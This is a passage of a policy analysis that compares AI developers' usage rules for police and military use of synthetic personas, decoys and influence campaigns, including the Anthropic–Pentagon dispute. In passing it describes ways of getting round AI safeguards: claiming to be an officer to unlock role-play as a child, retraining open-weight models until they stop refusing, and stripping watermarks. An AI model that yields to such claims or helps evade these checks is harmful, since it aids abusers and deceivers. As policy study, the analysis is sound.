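Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans deceptive actions, tracking people without their consent, and passing off AI output as entirely human work to deceive. It has no clause on police or armies, but Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans deception, fake engagement, espionage and military use. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, government agencies can ask permission for banned uses, and the company considers requests case by case. The policy of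 SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, took effect on 14 August. It bans fake accounts, espionage and deceptive impersonation of real people, and has no stated exception for governments.

The developers do enforce these rules, but the state users in their published cases are mostly foreign rivals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists state propaganda institutions among the users the company cut off. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user wanted help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the same user also had status reports to edit on a wider set of covert operations, which the refusal had evidently not stopped.

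No developer is known to have cut off a democratic government's own agency for running synthetic personas. The closest case is the Israeli firm STOIC, which was a contractor. Either such agencies use other tools, they have permission, or nobody has noticed them.

### Anthropic's government exceptions and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was early to write exceptions for governments. In June 2024, its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contracts that let selected agencies use its models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including identifying covert influence campaigns. The ban on disinformation campaigns stayed in place, so an agency could use Claude, Anthropic's model, to study a network like PRISONBREAK but not to build one. The current policy is looser as written. It lets Anthropic tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers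 if the company judges the safeguards adequate, and it does not list any bans that must stay in place.

The Pentagon then went much further and asked its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*. On 27 February, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk to national security under a law meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the designation while the case went on, and in April an appeals court in Washington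 refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

Other companies accepted broader terms. Axios reported days before the deadline that xAI had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement within a day of the designation. The contract language it published allowed use for all lawful purposes, but the company said it had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that its staff and safety systems would stay involved.

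Anthropic's two refusals concerned weapons and surveillance, not fake accounts. But a clause that permits any lawful use would probably permit fake accounts too, because American law freely lets the Pentagon run clandestine ones. The dispute could therefore have settled the question of military personas without anyone raising it.

OpenAI has since set out what it will refuse any government. Its principles for national security partnerships rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. The company added these principles to its usage policies in November, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). They don't exclude intelligence or offensive military operations as such, and they don't list covert influence abroad among the uses OpenAI refuses.

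### Four requests

The policies are easier to compare when applied to specific requests. The examples below assume that a police force or army without a special contract makes the same request to each company.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama 4) | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed portrait of an invented teenager for a decoy | Forbidden (text equivalent) | Needs approval | Forbidden on its face | Forbidden (text equivalent) | Forbidden if it fronts a fake account |
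| Chatbot that plays a minor in sexual conversation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| False activist in a protest group | Forbidden | Needs approval, and may conflict with its principles | Forbidden on its face | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Accounts for a foreign influence campaign | Forbidden | Needs approval, and the principles are silent | Forbidden on its face | Forbidden | Forbidden |

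The answers could change with special permission, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all allow for exceptions. SpaceXSI's public policy evidently doesn't describe everything the company has agreed with the Pentagon.

A portrait of a fictional child with nothing sexual in it breaks no content rule, but a detective's purpose in requesting it can break the company's policy. A designer working on a school brochure could type the same request for a photo of a smiling 15-year-old boy in a hooded top, so the software can't tell the two users apart. Unless the detective explains, the company will probably never learn of the violation.

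Claude and Llama 4 produce text rather than photographs, so the equivalent request to them is for the boy's biography and messages. Anthropic's policy forbids "generating content designed to impersonate a minor", but lists this as an example of facilitating grooming. The rule is presumably aimed at adults who pose as a 14-year-old to win a real child's trust. A decoy poses as a child to catch such adults, but the wording covers both. A sentence on authorised decoys would settle whether the policy allows them.

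This is the easiest of the four to justify, because it spares real children and the officer still writes the messages. A developer could reasonably approve it on condition that police keep the picture non-sexual, check it against real faces and record how they used it.

All five policies forbid sexualising children, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's explicitly include role-play. The main argument for letting police use a chatbot that poses as a child is that it could spare detectives years of writing to offenders. The argument against is stronger, because offenders would want a model that convincingly plays a child in a sexual conversation. A leak would give them the police version, and anyone could try to unlock the same behaviour in the public version by claiming to be an officer.

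Police don't seem to need a model that writes as a sexualised child. In Livonia the suspect supplied the sexual content, and New York's Transaction Intercept only chooses among replies that people wrote beforehand. A model in that role has to understand a suspect's explicit messages but never writes as a sexualised child. OpenAI would still have to approve this as a law enforcement use, and Anthropic's ban on monitoring people in investigations would probably prohibit it.

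Anthropic's policy forbids police from using AI to pose as an activist on two grounds, as a fake persona and as surveillance of a person's associations. OpenAI's position is less clear. Its principles oppose using AI to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, and oppose "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring. A police force could argue that one persona in one group, approved by a senior officer, is neither. Meta's rule on private information leaves similar room because it exempts anyone with a legal right to collect that information, but its ban on deceiving people has no such exemption.

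Refusal is the better default because most of the people deceived would not be suspects. When police have real evidence that a group is planning violence, they can investigate the people involved. An exception could require a judge's approval for a named target.

Anthropic's policy bans hiding the sponsor of a message, so it would apply to the influence campaign even if every post were true. Meta's definition of disinformation includes accurate information presented in a misleading way. Google's wording is vaguer. Its ban on misleading claims about governmental processes and harmful health practices would cover the campaign's posts about China's vaccine, and its ban on other "deceptive actions" would cover nearly everything else in the campaign.

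OpenAI's position is the hardest to predict. It has banned users for doing this work for China, and its policies forbid deceit. Under its principles, staff are also to judge government requests by whether they benefit people and strengthen democratic governance. Reviewers could disagree about whether a covert campaign to help Iranians overthrow their rulers passes that test. A company that thinks such campaigns corrode public debate, whoever runs them, would do better to put that in writing before a military official asks for help with one.

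### One rule for everyone

A developer could refuse every user the same things, as Facebook did in its letters, so that it would not have to rank governments. Chinese police can presumably claim legal authority for their online campaigns too, and OpenAI can more easily defend banning them if it would refuse the Pentagon the same help. A uniform rule is also simple to train into a model, because the model can respond the same way whether or not a user claims to be a police officer.

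A flat ban does the most harm to the best uses, because it treats the invented boy in Livonia like the Mossad's fake influencers. It also lets a company override a legislature. Germany's parliament debated synthetic abuse images at length and required court approval for their use, while a company can change its usage policy with a few weeks' notice and no vote. Most people would probably want the company to refuse to make sexual images of children anyway, but the same power lets it refuse requests for portraits and biographies.

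The company would enforce a flat rule with refusals, automated monitoring and bans, which work much better against large-scale use. Generating 300 biographies for Iranian housewives in a week leaves a pattern that a detective's single portrait does not. A uniform rule would therefore hinder influence operations far more than decoys, which roughly matches the harm each does. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how well such a rule works.

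### Exceptions for verified agencies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen this approach, which lets a company allow the portrait but refuse the false activist. The company can also set conditions that the law does not impose, such as a named responsible officer, complete logs and a cap on open conversations.

OpenAI's principles require human judgement to be real in practice, and warn that reviewers may defer to the software or lack the time to check it. This is a useful test for level 4 personas, and a detective who nominally supervises 50 chatbots would fail it.

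The objections are about who decides and who can see the decision. A company that earns money from an agency has a reason to find its requests acceptable. OpenAI plans to build up "case law" from its decisions, but it commits only to sharing the precedents internally and telling the public when its principles change. Without access to the precedents, outsiders can't cite them when challenging later decisions. The company could publish anonymised summaries, or at least the number of approvals for each type of use, as Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner does for undercover deployments.

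Vendors make it harder for developers to verify state users. Massive Blue sells personas to sheriffs, so a developer's direct customer may be a New York company that serves dozens of police forces. Developers would have to name each force and each use in their approval. Otherwise, a vendor approved to sell personas for trafficking investigations could also sell ones that pose as protest recruiters.

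Developers can enforce these limits on ordinary servers through contracts and logs. On classified networks they may see very little, and OpenAI accepts that its visibility there "may appropriately be limited". It proposes audit logs, software that detects misuse, and access for government overseers with the right clearance. It also commits not to deploy powerful AI where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee it. Taken literally, this would rule out supplying AI for clandestine online military operations, which Congress hears about only afterwards.

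The Pentagon dispute also showed that a contractual limit lasts only as long as the company is willing to lose the customer. The Pentagon tried to make that loss much larger than one contract.

### Any lawful use

The democratic argument for letting governments do whatever the law allows is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. OpenAI makes part of this argument in its principles, which state that "a small group of private actors" should not decide how governments use AI. Armies also have a practical reason, since a commander can't rely on a tool that its supplier might withdraw during an operation.

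The argument for deferring to the law is weak for synthetic personas because so little law governs their use, especially by armies and intelligence services. In these cases, deferring to the law lets the agency that wants to act decide for itself. A global company also cannot apply the rule evenly. It must either accept every country's idea of what is lawful, including China's, or choose which governments to trust, which again requires it to verify agencies.

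This option also leaves a developer with almost nothing to enforce, because the customer's lawyers decide what is lawful and the developer must treat a refusal by the model as a fault to fix. A company could waive its limits on use but still insist on complete, tamper-proof logs that inspectors or a congressional committee could read. That would respect the government's right to decide how it uses the model, while making its decisions harder to hide.

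A developer can set different rules for different uses. A uniform ban makes sense for sexual role-play as a child and for covert influence, where an exception would endanger many people outside the operation. Verified exceptions suit portraits and officer-written decoys, where a court will usually examine the result. A lawful-use clause would not work better for any of these four uses.

### Watermarks that expose a decoy

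Even an approved portrait isn't safe to use if a suspect can check it for a mark showing that it is AI-generated. Some developers attach a label to the file, which often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the picture to an app. Others hide a watermark in the pixels, which is much harder to lose. Google's watermark is called SynthID, and its Gemini app lets anyone upload a picture and ask whether it contains the mark.

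Removing the watermark from AI-generated content would often break the developer's rules. SpaceXSI's policy forbids stripping or altering embedded watermarks, and Google's forbids passing off AI output as human work in order to deceive. The remaining option is for police to use an unmarked version, which the EU rules seem to allow.

An image generator that doesn't mark its output would also be useful to fraudsters and propagandists, so the developer would have to keep it on its own servers, restrict it to named officers and store a copy of every picture. This may not be worth the effort for a single sting, since an officer can use age regression software that adds no mark, or use marked pictures and accept that some suspects will check for the mark.

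Developers should refuse state requests to omit watermarks from content for influence operations. A watermark is one of the few things that could have warned newsrooms in time that the Evin video was fake. If states can order unmarked video, journalists can infer less from a missing watermark.

### Models that anyone can download

All of this depends on the developer being able to see or stop what its customers do, and it can't do either with an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Meta's FAQ states that the company has no access to a Llama model's inputs or outputs once someone has downloaded it. The person running the model can also retrain it until it stops refusing requests.

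Llama 4's policy still applies to that copy as a contract and forbids most of what a covert operator would want to do. But Meta would have to learn of the breach from someone else, then decide whether to sue a police force or an army. In November 2024 it also opened Llama to American defence and security agencies and their contractors, despite the policy's ban on military use. Meta keeps more control over the newer models it hosts itself, which have separate terms that ConductAtlas tracks.

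So an agency refused by every hosted service could still make all four personas. That weakens the case for a flat ban, since a refusal may only move the work to a weaker model whose use no outside company logs. It also weakens the complaint that refusals endanger children, because police who need a portrait can make one with an image generator on their own computer. A refusal still makes the agency set up and answer for the system itself, and denies it the strongest models for long conversations.

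Developers of open-weight models make their main decision before release, when they can filter abuse images out of the training data, test how easily someone could retrain the model to play a child, and hold back a version that fails that test.

Platforms keep some control over synthetic personas even when AI developers do not, because a persona needs an account whichever model wrote its biography. The platform can see the account's phone number, its login times and the other accounts on the same device. It can also require an identity document or a live selfie, though the personas that US Special Operations Command requested in 2024 might pass both checks.
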